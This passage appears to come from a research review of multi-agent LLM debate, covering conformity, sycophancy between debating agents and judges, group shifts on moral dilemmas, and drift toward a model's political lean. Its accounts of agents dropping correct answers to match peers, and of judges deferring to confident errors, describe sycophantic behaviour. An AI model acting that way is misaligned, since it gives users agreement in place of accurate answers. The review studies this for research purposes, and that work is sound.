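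Estornell and Liu tested this tendency by showing a model 11 replies, varying how many gave a particular answer, and recording how often the model gave that answer next. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were all more likely to give the answer when more of the replies gave it. A later theoretical study, *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, predicts that a bias spreads through the whole group once the agents' conformity passes a critical level, which depends on the models' initial bias and on random variation in their replies.

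### Correct answers abandoned

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (September 2025) found that debate can make a group's majority vote less accurate. If agents only followed the majority, debate would waste computation but leave the vote unchanged. The study used groups of three agents built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which debated for two rounds after giving their opening answers. The questions came from CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday matters), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The table gives the percentage of questions the majority got right before and after the debate, for seven of the ten groups.

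| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
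| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Each figure averages five runs of 100 questions, with standard errors of roughly 1 to 4 points, so many of the individual changes could be due to chance. The pattern across all ten groups is clearer, with debate lowering accuracy for every group on CommonsenseQA and for seven on MMLU but raising it for six on GSM8K. Having a majority of stronger agents didn't reliably prevent losses, since the group of two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral agent did slightly worse after debate on all three tests.

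Wynn and colleagues traced the losses to individual agents. More agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. A correct agent was most likely to give up its answer when no other agent shared it, and correct agents that kept theirs in the first round of debate were less likely to do so in the second. How often agents gave up correct answers varied a good deal between models and tests.

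Wynn and colleagues also tried to give the agents a reason to resist pressure to agree. Political scientists have found that when people are paid for accuracy, their answers to factual questions depend less on party loyalty. Wynn and colleagues therefore told each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that its goal was to maximize the total. The payoff did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases these switches increased.

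The payoff existed only as a sentence in the prompt, and nothing happened to an agent that ignored it, so its failure may not mean that the agents' deference is too strong for an instruction to remove. The three-agent example suggests that the payoff may also have failed because a dissenter that wants to be right should often switch, since the others' disagreement is evidence against its answer. An incentive for accuracy helps only an agent that can tell when its own reasoning is better than its peers'.

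### Debaters who give in and judges who go along

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tried to measure how much of the problem is sycophancy between agents, which they define as agreeing excessively with another agent at the expense of one's own job in the debate. A debater is supposed to maintain an accurate position under disagreement, so a sycophantic one abandons a right answer to match a wrong one. A judge is supposed to assess the arguments, and a sycophantic one goes along with a confident or polished reply that contains errors.

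The experiments, published in September 2025, used Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in groups of two or three that debated for five rounds. The debates had either no judge or a Qwen3 judge that chose among the debaters' answers. Among debates that began in disagreement with at least one agent right, Yao and colleagues measured the share that did not end in the right answer, which they call the disagreement collapse rate.

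On CommonsenseQA, two Qwen3 agents without a judge had a failure rate of 81.7%, and two Llama agents 86.4%. With a judge, the rates fell to about 41% for both pairs. The rates with and without a judge are not directly comparable, because a pair without a judge succeeds only if both agents end up right, so continued disagreement counts as a failure, while a judge has to choose an answer. When two agents disagree and one is right, a judge choosing between them at random would fail 50% of the time, so a failure rate of 41% means the judge gained only a little from reading the debate.

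Yao and colleagues tested whether sycophancy explained the failures by having GPT-5-mini rate each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). Debaters with higher ratings abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90 across the CommonsenseQA settings. This correlation is partly a result of the rating method, because the instructions told GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their answers to match others. For judges, the correlation between the rating and wrong decisions was 0.64. The judges' failures are harder to attribute to sycophancy, because accuracy hardly changed when the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions in eight steps, from insisting on correctness to pleasing the debaters.

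The debaters' ratings were lowest in the first round and rose as debates went on. This is consistent with Wynn and colleagues' finding that agents' resistance weakened in the second round, and is a bad sign for debates that last hundreds of rounds.

### Debate compared with a second look

Shu's second-look condition showed how much agreement can arise without any peers. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, May 2026) compared the accuracy of debate with that of a second look, using groups of ten copies of one model (Qwen2.5 7B, Ministral 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B). After their opening answers, the agents revised twice, each time under one of three conditions. In debate, they read the answers and shortened reasoning of all nine others. In self-correction, they got the same instructions but saw only their own previous answer. In the third condition, they read reasoning about unrelated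 problems, which shows the effect of irrelevant extra text.

One test, GSM-Hard, replaces the numbers in school mathematics problems with large and unusual ones. The other, MMLU-Hard, consists of difficult MMLU questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

| Model and test | Single answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
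|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Ministral 3, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Ministral 3, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Debate did much better than a single answer in several of these rows, but self-correction did better than debate in all six. For Llama, the gap between self-correction and debate is small enough to be chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, because every agent had to read what all the others wrote.

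Bertalanič and Fortuna identify three routes to failure:

- **Conformity.** Agents adopted the answer that was most common among their peers, up to 85.5% of the time. Qwen2.5 agents that saw only two peers on GSM-Hard conformed almost as often (69.4%) as those that saw nine (73.4%).
- **Fragility.** Reading other agents' reasoning upset answers that had been right. Ministral agents with a correct answer on GSM-Hard gave it up 70.0% of the time. They weren't joining a consensus, since the group agreed less after debate than after self-correction.
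- **A vote that discards the right answer.** On 53.0% of the GSM-Hard problems at least one Ministral agent had the right answer at the end, but the group chose it on only 20.7%.

The last figure is a fair measure of lost knowledge on GSM-Hard, where a lucky guess is unlikely. It means less on MMLU-Hard, which has four options per question, because at least one of ten agents guessing at random would be right about 94% of the time. Ministral's fragility may also be partly an artefact of the 350-token limit on answers in GSM-Hard. In a trial with the same limit on MMLU-Hard, 82.2% of Ministral's replies were invalid because they became too long after it read its peers' answers. With a higher limit there, Ministral conformed much more and was no longer especially fragile.

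Majority-following isn't the only danger in debate. The Ministral groups failed to solve 100 GSM-Hard problems through debate that self-correction solved, and on 56 of these, more than half of the ten agents had been right at the start.

### Counting corrections as well as losses

A study that counts only abandoned right answers gives a one-sided picture of debate. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, September 2026) counts both collapses, where debate turns a right majority into a wrong one, and corrections, where it does the reverse. Three copies of one model answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and then debated for three rounds.

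With GLM-4.6, the three agents started with a right majority on 152 of 200 questions. Debate lost 6 of those and corrected 5 of the other 48, so accuracy went from 76.0% to 75.5%, and the small change hid eleven reversals. The arithmetic behind this applies to any debate. Let q be the share of questions on which the opening majority is right, k the share of those that debate loses, and c the share of wrong majorities that it corrects. Then

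change in accuracy = (1 − q)·c − q·k

GLM-4.6 corrected 10.4% of wrong majorities and lost 3.9% of right ones. The correction rate was 2.6 times the loss rate, but there were 3.2 times as many right majorities as wrong ones, so more majorities went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. To improve, a group that starts out right 95% of the time has to correct errors at more than 19 times the rate at which it loses right answers. Better models therefore start a debate with fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose.

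Across 6,925 debates with models from several developers, Li and colleagues counted 253 collapses, in which the models lost a correct opening majority. Of these, 59% began in the first round of debate. The 6,525 debates with open models had 251 of the collapses but also 804 corrections, so stopping at the opening vote would have lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised their answers about equally often, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Sonnet 2.2%. Among six Qwen models, the share lost ranged from 5% to 48%.

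Li and colleagues also compared debate with self-correction, mostly using models that reason at length before answering, and found the opposite of what Bertalanič and Fortuna did. In all eleven settings with reasoning models, debate produced more correct answers than self-correction, though the difference was distinguishable from chance in only seven.

Much of the disagreement between the two studies seems to come from ties, where three agents give three different answers and there is no majority. Across the twelve settings with repeated runs, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate when a tie counted as wrong. When Li and colleagues gave ties the credit that a random choice would earn, private revision ranged from 1.6 points less accurate to 0.4 points more accurate. For example, on difficult mathematics problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 72 right majorities and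 corrected only 22 wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose from 78.3% to 81.4%. It started without a majority on 207 of the 1,324 problems, and debate led to the right answer on at least 91 of those.

The 804 corrections in the main experiment may also include ties. The program broke ties by taking the alphabetically first answer. A three-way split could therefore count as a wrong majority, and if the debate later settled on the right answer, that would count as a correction. In a sample of the records, this rule decided about 10% of the majorities. Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment used ten agents, which tie less often than three, and broke ties by the agents' stated confidence.

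### Where debate helps

Estornell and Liu report the largest gain in any of these studies, although their theory is mostly about how debate fails. On arithmetic problems of the form a·b·c + d·e·f, GPT-3.5 answered 53% correctly alone and 88% after six copies had debated for ten rounds. On MMLU, the figures were 73% and 74%. Part of the arithmetic gain may come from the vote, since agents that miscalculate usually get different wrong numbers, while agents that calculate correctly all get the same one. But an agent that reads a worked sum can also redo it and find its own mistake, whereas a dispute about a law exam question can't be settled so simply.

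A third agent also seems to help. In Yao and colleagues' experiments on MMLU-Pro, two Qwen3 agents without a judge were right 66.6% of the time, about the same as one Qwen3 (66.5%). Three Qwen3 agents reached 72.1%, and two Qwen3 agents with one Llama reached 73.0%. These gains are relative to a single answer, so some of the improvement could come from a three-way vote rather than from debate.

Debate can help a mixed group when the other members can follow the strongest member's reasoning. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the accuracy of a group with one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Llama agents from 88.4% to 92.8% on GSM8K, and that of a group with one agent of each model from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 93.2% on GSM8K and 82.6% on MMLU. Debate recovered some of the accuracy lost by including weaker models, but anyone who knew which model was strongest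 would have done better to ask only that one.

Debate does best when agents can check a step once they have seen it, and when their opening answers are scattered or often wrong. When most agents start out right, or can't check each other's claims, it mostly removes disagreement. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) contrasts problems that have a verifiable answer with open-ended opinion questions. If the answer is verifiable, a flawed argument can be exposed, although the group may still follow whoever sounds most confident. An open-ended question has no answer to converge on, so any agreement has to come from the exchange itself.

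## Groups of agents on moral and political questions

Agents can also agree on an open-ended question because they are copies of one model and share its lean, the answer it tends towards whatever role it plays. If discussion brings out that lean, the whole group moves together without any agent giving in to another. The same agreement can result from yielding, where an agent changes its position because others hold a different one. Without an answer key, researchers have to tell the two apart by comparing the agents' conclusions alone with their conclusions in a group.

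### Harming one person to save several

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, July 2025) tested whether agents approve of harming one person to benefit several more readily in groups than alone. Moral philosophers call such approval utilitarian because it judges an act by its overall consequences rather than by whether it breaks a moral rule. The study used six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3 32B and QwQ. Its main dilemmas came from moral psychology. In a "personal" dilemma the harm is direct, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others. In an "impersonal" one it is indirect, such as flipping a switch that will kill one person and save many.

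An agent working alone wrote an argument and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds. The researchers asked them to reach a consensus, and every message ended with a rating. Afterwards each agent wrote a final reflection and rating, and the researchers told it that the others would not see them.

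Groups gave higher ratings than single agents on personal dilemmas but not on impersonal ones. The study reports the shift in log odds, and the figure for personal dilemmas was 0.594. This means that the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in a group. If an agent alone rated an act above neutral 20% of the time, for example, the same agent in a group would do so about 31% of the time. Pairs and groups of three did not differ reliably. The models did:

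| Model | Shift in log odds | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (significant only in groups of three) | 0.57 | 1.8 |

Keshmirian and colleagues print in full one discussion about a parent in occupied territory who must hand over one of two children for lethal experiments or lose both. The two agents opened with ratings of 2 and 3, and by the last round both gave 6. One went up to 7 in its private reflection. If the agents had only yielded to each other, they would have finished between 2 and 3. But each agent praised the other's previous message, and they kept concluding that their ratings might still be too low. One agent first raised the psychological damage to the parent and the surviving child. In the second round it introduced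 the idea of "moral resilience", which recurred in every later message, and the same damage was now described as an opportunity for growth. This looks like the amplification in the one-number model, where each message adds a little to the one before. This is only one transcript, and the researchers chose it to illustrate the effect.

Human groups also become more utilitarian when they deliberate. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that attributed the human shift solely to groups giving more weight to consequences. They looked for the same cause in the models with a questionnaire that separately measures sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a preference for doing nothing. The average result across all six models resembled the human one, but the individual models differed. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when doing so brought the best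 outcome. QwQ groups favoured the best outcome more generally. Llama 3.3 groups became more favourable even to some choices with the worst outcome, which is inconsistent with utilitarianism. The researchers concluded that the models reach a similar result to people, but in different ways from people and from one another.

The shift on personal dilemmas is much better established than these explanations. Two of the key results on mechanism were barely significant (p = 0.045 and 0.049) in a study that ran many tests. Keshmirian and colleagues also report that groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but their estimates by model for impartiality are negative or close to zero, while those for willingness to cause direct harm are positive for five of the six models. Taken at face value, these estimates suggest that groups became more tolerant of harm without becoming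 more impartial. On another set of dilemmas, Qwen2.5 groups approved less of harmful actions than single agents did, and Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 groups approved less of harmful omissions. So the shift is not a general move towards utilitarianism.

Two simpler causes, politeness and repeated consideration, might explain part of the increase. Single agents' average ratings on personal dilemmas ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, below the neutral 4, so a habit of softening firm judgments in polite discussion would also raise them. Agents in groups also considered the dilemma six times before the final reflection, whereas lone agents gave their rating without earlier rounds of discussion. The study had no condition in which a single agent reconsidered repeatedly. In Shu's code-judging experiment, asking models to look again produced most of the convergence without any discussion.

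### Everyday disputes and speaking order

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had language models debate everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and strangers decide who was at fault. The study used the 1,000 posts from early 2025 on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated the posts in pairs. Each agent chose one of five verdicts: the writer is at fault, the other side is, everyone is, no one is, or more information is needed. A debate stopped when the agents agreed, or after four rounds.

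When both agents answered at the same time, they often agreed in the first round, before either had read a word from the other. The remaining debates showed large differences in who gave way:

| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Never agreed | Changed their first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
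| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

The percentages are shares of all 1,000 disputes. When debating GPT-4.1, Gemini could change its verdict only on the 46% where the two initially disagreed, and it did so on most of them. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in six debates.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen then had the agents speak in turn, so that the second could read the first one's verdict before choosing its own. In this format, GPT-4.1 became one of the most compliant models. Nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round when Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, compared with 40% when the order was reversed. Gemini also agreed with whoever preceded it about 90% of the time. In debates among all three models, GPT-4.1 brought over 70% of disputes to a verdict in the writer's favour when it spoke first and Claude spoke last, but not when Claude spoke second.

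The researchers fitted a statistical model to separate agents' tendency to repeat their own verdicts from their tendency to copy others'. If an agent had given a verdict in the previous round, its odds of giving it again were 8.3 times higher for GPT-4.1, 4.4 times for Claude and 2.8 times for Gemini. If another agent had just given a verdict in the same round, the odds of copying it were 9.2 times higher for GPT-4.1 and 5.2 times for Gemini, but hardly changed for Claude (1.03). GPT-4.1 therefore seems to have kept its verdicts in the simultaneous debates more because it had already written them than because it held strong views. A designer can make the same model look stubborn or deferential by changing when each agent speaks.

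Setting up a debate also changed some answers before any argument took place. Gemini cleared the writer of blame in 26% to 27% of disputes when asked alone, but in 51% to 52% in the first round of a simultaneous debate, when it had read no other agent's verdict. Its opening verdict in a debate matched its solo verdict only a little over half the time, compared with about 86% for GPT-4.1. The instructions for a debate differ from those for a solo judgment, and that difference was enough to shift Gemini's opening position.

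In the first round, models from different developers leaned the same way. GPT-4.1 cleared the writer in at least 75% of the disputes, and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in about 91%, although these were the posts that divided human commenters most. Two models with those rates must agree on at least about two thirds of the disputes, even if neither reads the other's reasons. A reader who saw only the final verdicts might mistake that agreement for the result of deliberation.

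The agents' reasons converged along with their verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each message with up to five values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. The overlap between the two agents' values rose by 30% to 60% in debates that went from disagreement to consensus, and by 6% to 17% in debates that stayed unresolved. GPT-4.1 appealed more to autonomy and honest communication, and agents that changed their verdict to match it often took up those values too. The values may have persuaded them, or they may have switched for another reason and then adopted GPT-4.1's values to justify the new verdict. The labels are also rough, since a human judge and Gemini typically agreed on about three or four values out of five.

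Instructions affected how often the models changed their verdicts and reached agreement, but not how the models ranked. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told agents to value consensus as much as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often, and GPT-4.1 remained the least flexible. When they told agents to focus on convincing the opponent, the share of unresolved debates rose for every pair, from 9.4% to 18.4% for Claude and GPT-4.1. Small models had trouble reaching agreement even when they changed their verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict more than any other model (45%), yet failed to reach agreement in 28% to 31% of disputes, roughly twice as often as the 70B version, or more. The researchers ran each experiment once, so the totals are more reliable than the outcome of any single dispute.

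### Assigned sides and the model's own lean

Political debates make a shared lean easier to see, because researchers can assign agents to opposite sides and track how their opinions change. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, found that agents with differing opinions moved to a consensus in line with the scientific evidence. This models people poorly, since many still reject the scientific consensus on climate change. When the researchers instructed the agents to show confirmation bias, favouring evidence for what they already believed, their opinions diverged instead.

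Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, found the same drift on questions that science does not settle. Their agents played Republicans and Democrats debating divisive American issues, and tended to drift towards the base model's own social and political biases even when these conflicted with their assigned roles. To test whether the biases caused the drift, the researchers altered them by training the base model on agents' answers to questions about their political views. The agents' behaviour in debates shifted to match the altered model.

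*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that in the Taubenfeld experiments, agents' attitudes stayed the same or moved towards the centre when two Republicans talked without a neutral agent, or two Democrats talked with one. Like-minded people often become more extreme together in an echo chamber, but these agents did not, which fits the idea that they were responding more to the model's political lean than to each other.

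A model's lean comes from its training, and models from 2023 and 2024 are now several generations old, so the direction in which those agents drifted is weak evidence about current systems. The results are still useful as a warning that assigning an agent an opinion only adds a sentence to its context and leaves the lean in its weights unchanged.

In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau, Pansanella and Rossetti, 2025), agents discussed the ship of Theseus, an old puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced. One agent argued for its opinion, and the other could accept, reject or ignore the argument. Populations of agents converged on one opinion, mostly agreement with the statement under discussion. Agents were more open to arguments that pointed towards agreement with the statement, whoever made them. This pattern matches neither sycophancy,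 in which an agent accepts whatever its partner believes, nor bounded confidence, a common theory that people are influenced only by opinions close to their own. The agents also produced many fallacious arguments, which helped to change opinions.

This lean came partly from the wording. The populations tended to agree with the statement whether it said that the ship was the same or that it was not, although the two versions contradict each other. A group with this tendency could unanimously accept a statement and then, if asked about the opposite statement, accept that just as unanimously. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, interpret the ship experiment as also showing some sycophancy. Both interpretations can be correct, since an agent may be inclined to agree with the statement and, to a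 lesser degree, with its partner.

### Separating a shared lean from yielding

Brockers and colleagues worked out how to measure these influences separately. In their experiments, two copies of a model began with assigned opinions on a scale from −2 to +2 and argued for five rounds. After each round the researchers asked both agents for their opinions, without leaving the question in the agents' context. A simplified form of their equation for how agent *i*'s opinion changes in one round is

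change in xᵢ = α·(xⱼ − xᵢ) + β·(L − xᵢ)

Here xⱼ is the partner's opinion and L is the model's lean. α measures how much the model yields to its partner, and β measures the pull of the lean. The full equation also contains a habit of agreeing with any statement, a pull towards the first speaker's opening position, and a gradual weakening of every influence.

In the simplified equation, a closing gap proves little because both yielding and a lean can produce it. Suppose two agents start at −1 and +1. If they only yield, with α = 0.25 and β = 0, the gap between them falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5, and their average stays at 0. If they only follow a lean of 1.5, with α = 0 and β = 0.5, the gap shrinks by the same amounts, but the average rises from 0 to 0.75 to 1.125. Equal yielding leaves the average unchanged, so any movement of the average points to a lean or to one agent yielding more than the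 other. Swapping the agents' starting sides helps distinguish these two cases.

Brockers and colleagues fitted the full equation to discussions of 12 statements, such as "Artificial intelligence is dangerous", "Humans do possess free will" and "Pizza is better than sushi", each in a normal and a negated form. In all six models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, two versions of Mixtral, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast), the lean explained more of the movement than any other influence. Most of the movement happened in the first round. Agents usually ended up near the opinion the model gave when it had no assigned view. That opinion was close to the end of the scale on subjects with a scientific consensus, such as vaccination, and near the middle on matters of taste.

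For GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the partner's opinion affected agents' opinions about as much as the lean did, or more. These two were the more capable models, but they also changed their opinions least, so the partner's share of the change was large partly because the total change was small. Grok's agents ended about as far apart as they began.

The habit of agreeing varied widely. In Llama it was about as strong as the lean itself, while Qwen had a slight habit of disagreeing. The researchers also trained five versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, each on messages expressing a different opinion, from strong denial to strong concern. The training changed the opinion that discussions moved toward. Where a panel of identical models settles therefore depends on the developer's choices, including choices made without the topic in mind. On a question such as AI succession,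 there is no independent way to say where the lean ought to be.

When agents' opinions start out spread evenly around a lean, the equation can't distinguish the lean from yielding, because the average isn't expected to move. A more direct test is to have agents answer the same questions repeatedly without hearing from each other. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, did this with much newer models in November 2026. Ten copies of one model, each given a one-sentence character such as a rural mechanic who doubts electric vehicles, discussed whether governments should subsidize them. The agents rated six statements after each of 20 rounds, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to +1. In the control, the agents still answered the questionnaire and could see their own earlier opinions,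 but they wrote and read no arguments.

The standard deviation of the ten opinions, shown in the table, started at 0.47 for every model. The control figures for four of the models are calculated from the differences the study reports.

| Model | After 20 rounds of discussion | After 20 rounds without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 |
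| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Claude Opus 5's agents converged almost completely, and they converged just as much when they could not communicate, so discussion did not cause the convergence. Someone who saw only the results with discussion would probably have attributed it to sycophancy or good arguments. Discussion made GPT-5.6 Sol's agents converge more than they did alone, and it kept Claude Sonnet 5's agents further apart. GPT-4.1's agents drifted apart when left alone, and discussion kept them closer together.

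The characters in that experiment had opinions but no strong commitment to them. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues used five fervent supporters and five fervent opponents instead, the result for Opus 5 was reversed. Without discussion, every agent of the five models tested kept to its side for all 20 rounds. With discussion, only 60% of Opus 5's agents were still on their assigned side at the end. A fifth had crossed to the other side, and the rest had presumably stopped exactly at neutral. Among the other models, 10% of GPT-5.6 Sol's agents and 3% of Claude Sonnet 5's left their sides, while none of GPT-4.1's or Gemini 3.7 Flash's did. Agents in the control neither wrote nor read arguments, so the shift may have come partly from writing arguments rather than from reading those of other agents. Even so, the same model can converge through a shared lean when its agents hold their views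 loosely and through interaction when they hold them firmly.

The newer models differ too much to say overall whether the problem has grown or shrunk. Claude Sonnet 5's agents kept far more of their disagreement than Sonnet 4.5's, but those of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol kept far less than those of the older GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is the most consistent across studies. It held its position in simultaneous debates about Reddit quarrels, shifted least on the sacrificial dilemmas, and its opposing groups of agents stayed divided on vehicle subsidies. The six models ranked in nearly the same order on the four-day working week as on vehicle subsidies, which suggests that how readily a model converges is fairly stable. However, both topics concern economic policy, and each result rests on three to five runs.

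The researchers also looked for the opposite outcome, a split into hostile camps. When all the agents started neutral, none of the models polarized, and the standard deviation of opinions was only about 0.03 at the end. Ko and Geiping's debates without assigned sides had a similar result. GPT-4.1's agents did move further apart when given group labels and told what each group believed. When agents could choose whom to listen to, GPT-4.1's preferred those who already agreed with them, which preserved the division without widening it. So far, disagreement within a uniform panel has lasted only when the designer wrote it in.

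## Large agent populations and simulated societies

Most of the experiments so far involved ten agents or fewer. In a population of hundreds or thousands, an agent meets only a few of the others and reads a small part of what they write. The tendency to agree might then weaken, or it might spread from one meeting to the next. Researchers have looked for this tendency in coordination games and on a public forum where AI agents post on their own.

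The best-known early simulation is Generative Agents (2023), in which Park and colleagues placed 25 agents in a virtual town. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, recount that the agents organized social events, formed relationships and coordinated plans without being programmed to, but that the designers had given them goals, memories and a social setting to elicit such behaviour. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, list larger successors, including Project Sid with about 1,000 agents and Chirper.ai with about 65,000. Even in a large population, agents can have little effect on one another.

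### How a population settles on a name

In a naming game, pairs of players try to choose the same arbitrary name. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents play it, all built from one model: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each step worked as follows:

1. The program picked two agents at random.
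2. Each agent chose one of ten letters, listed in random order, without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. If not, both lost 50.
4. The program added the two choices, the outcome and the score to each agent's memory, which held only the last five interactions.

The prompt instructed agents to maximize their own points and did not mention a population, so no agent could try to bring a population to agreement.

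Matches were rare at first. By about round 15, every agent in a population was choosing the same letter, though Llama 2 populations took longer. Populations of 200 agents agreed about as quickly, and populations choosing from 26 letters also agreed.

The agents' reactions to success and failure explain how this happens. In a version with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents that had just matched kept their letter 99.4% of the time, and those that had just failed switched 97.3% of the time. When one letter gets slightly ahead by chance, its users therefore match more often and keep using it, while each mismatch tends to convert a partner. This kind of feedback makes a small lead grow until it reaches a limit.

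The naming game rewards matching, and no letter is better than another, so the result doesn't show that a population would agree on a contested question. Ashery and colleagues cite other experiments in which agents reached consensus without an incentive, though group size limited this. Still, an instruction to reach consensus, like the one in the experiments on sacrificial dilemmas, gives debating agents some of the naming game's incentive to match.

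### A lean that the first choice does not show

Some letters won much more often than others, although each should win equally often if the agents had no preferences. The favourites differed between models. Sometimes the agents' initial preferences were the obvious cause. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A on their first turn, and the population always settled on A. But in the ten-letter game, populations of Llama 2 and Claude agents favoured particular letters even though the agents had no significant preference on their first turn.

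Ashery and colleagues traced why a population of agents moved towards M in a game where the only choices were Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from an even split over 10,000 trials. The average rate of choosing M was 48.7% after one interaction and 56.3% after two. The difference came mainly from agents whose experience was mixed. An agent that had failed twice, and whose latest partner had played M, switched to M 84.8% of the time. In the mirror-image case, where the latest partner had played Q, the agent switched to Q only 45.1% of the time. M therefore appeared in more successful matches, and the population moved towards it.

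The researchers call this a collective bias because agents look unbiased in isolation. But a single agent can also show the bias if its memory starts with two entries instead of none, so "no individual bias" means only that the agent's opening answer is unbiased. That answer would not have predicted the outcome here, although a model's unprompted opinion usually predicted it in the discussions that Brockers and colleagues ran.

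### How many agents it takes to change a convention

Once a population had agreed on a letter, it kept that letter indefinitely. Ashery and colleagues tested how firm this agreement was by starting populations in full agreement on Q or M and adding agents that always played the other letter. They looked for the smallest such "committed minority" that could convert everyone else.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a population's chosen letter ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B (1 agent in 48) to 67% with Llama 2 70B (16 agents in 24). It took more committed agents to overturn the stronger letter, the one that populations tended to choose anyway. Llama 3.1 populations that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents. In dynamical systems terms, the stronger letter has a larger and deeper basin of attraction.

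Laboratory experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%, and theoretical estimates range from 10% to 40%. The range for language models is much wider, but this may be partly because the Llama 3 70B agents remembered three interactions and the others five. A shorter memory should make an old convention easier to forget. The finding that the threshold depends on the letter is firmer, because it holds within a single model.

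### A forum for AI agents

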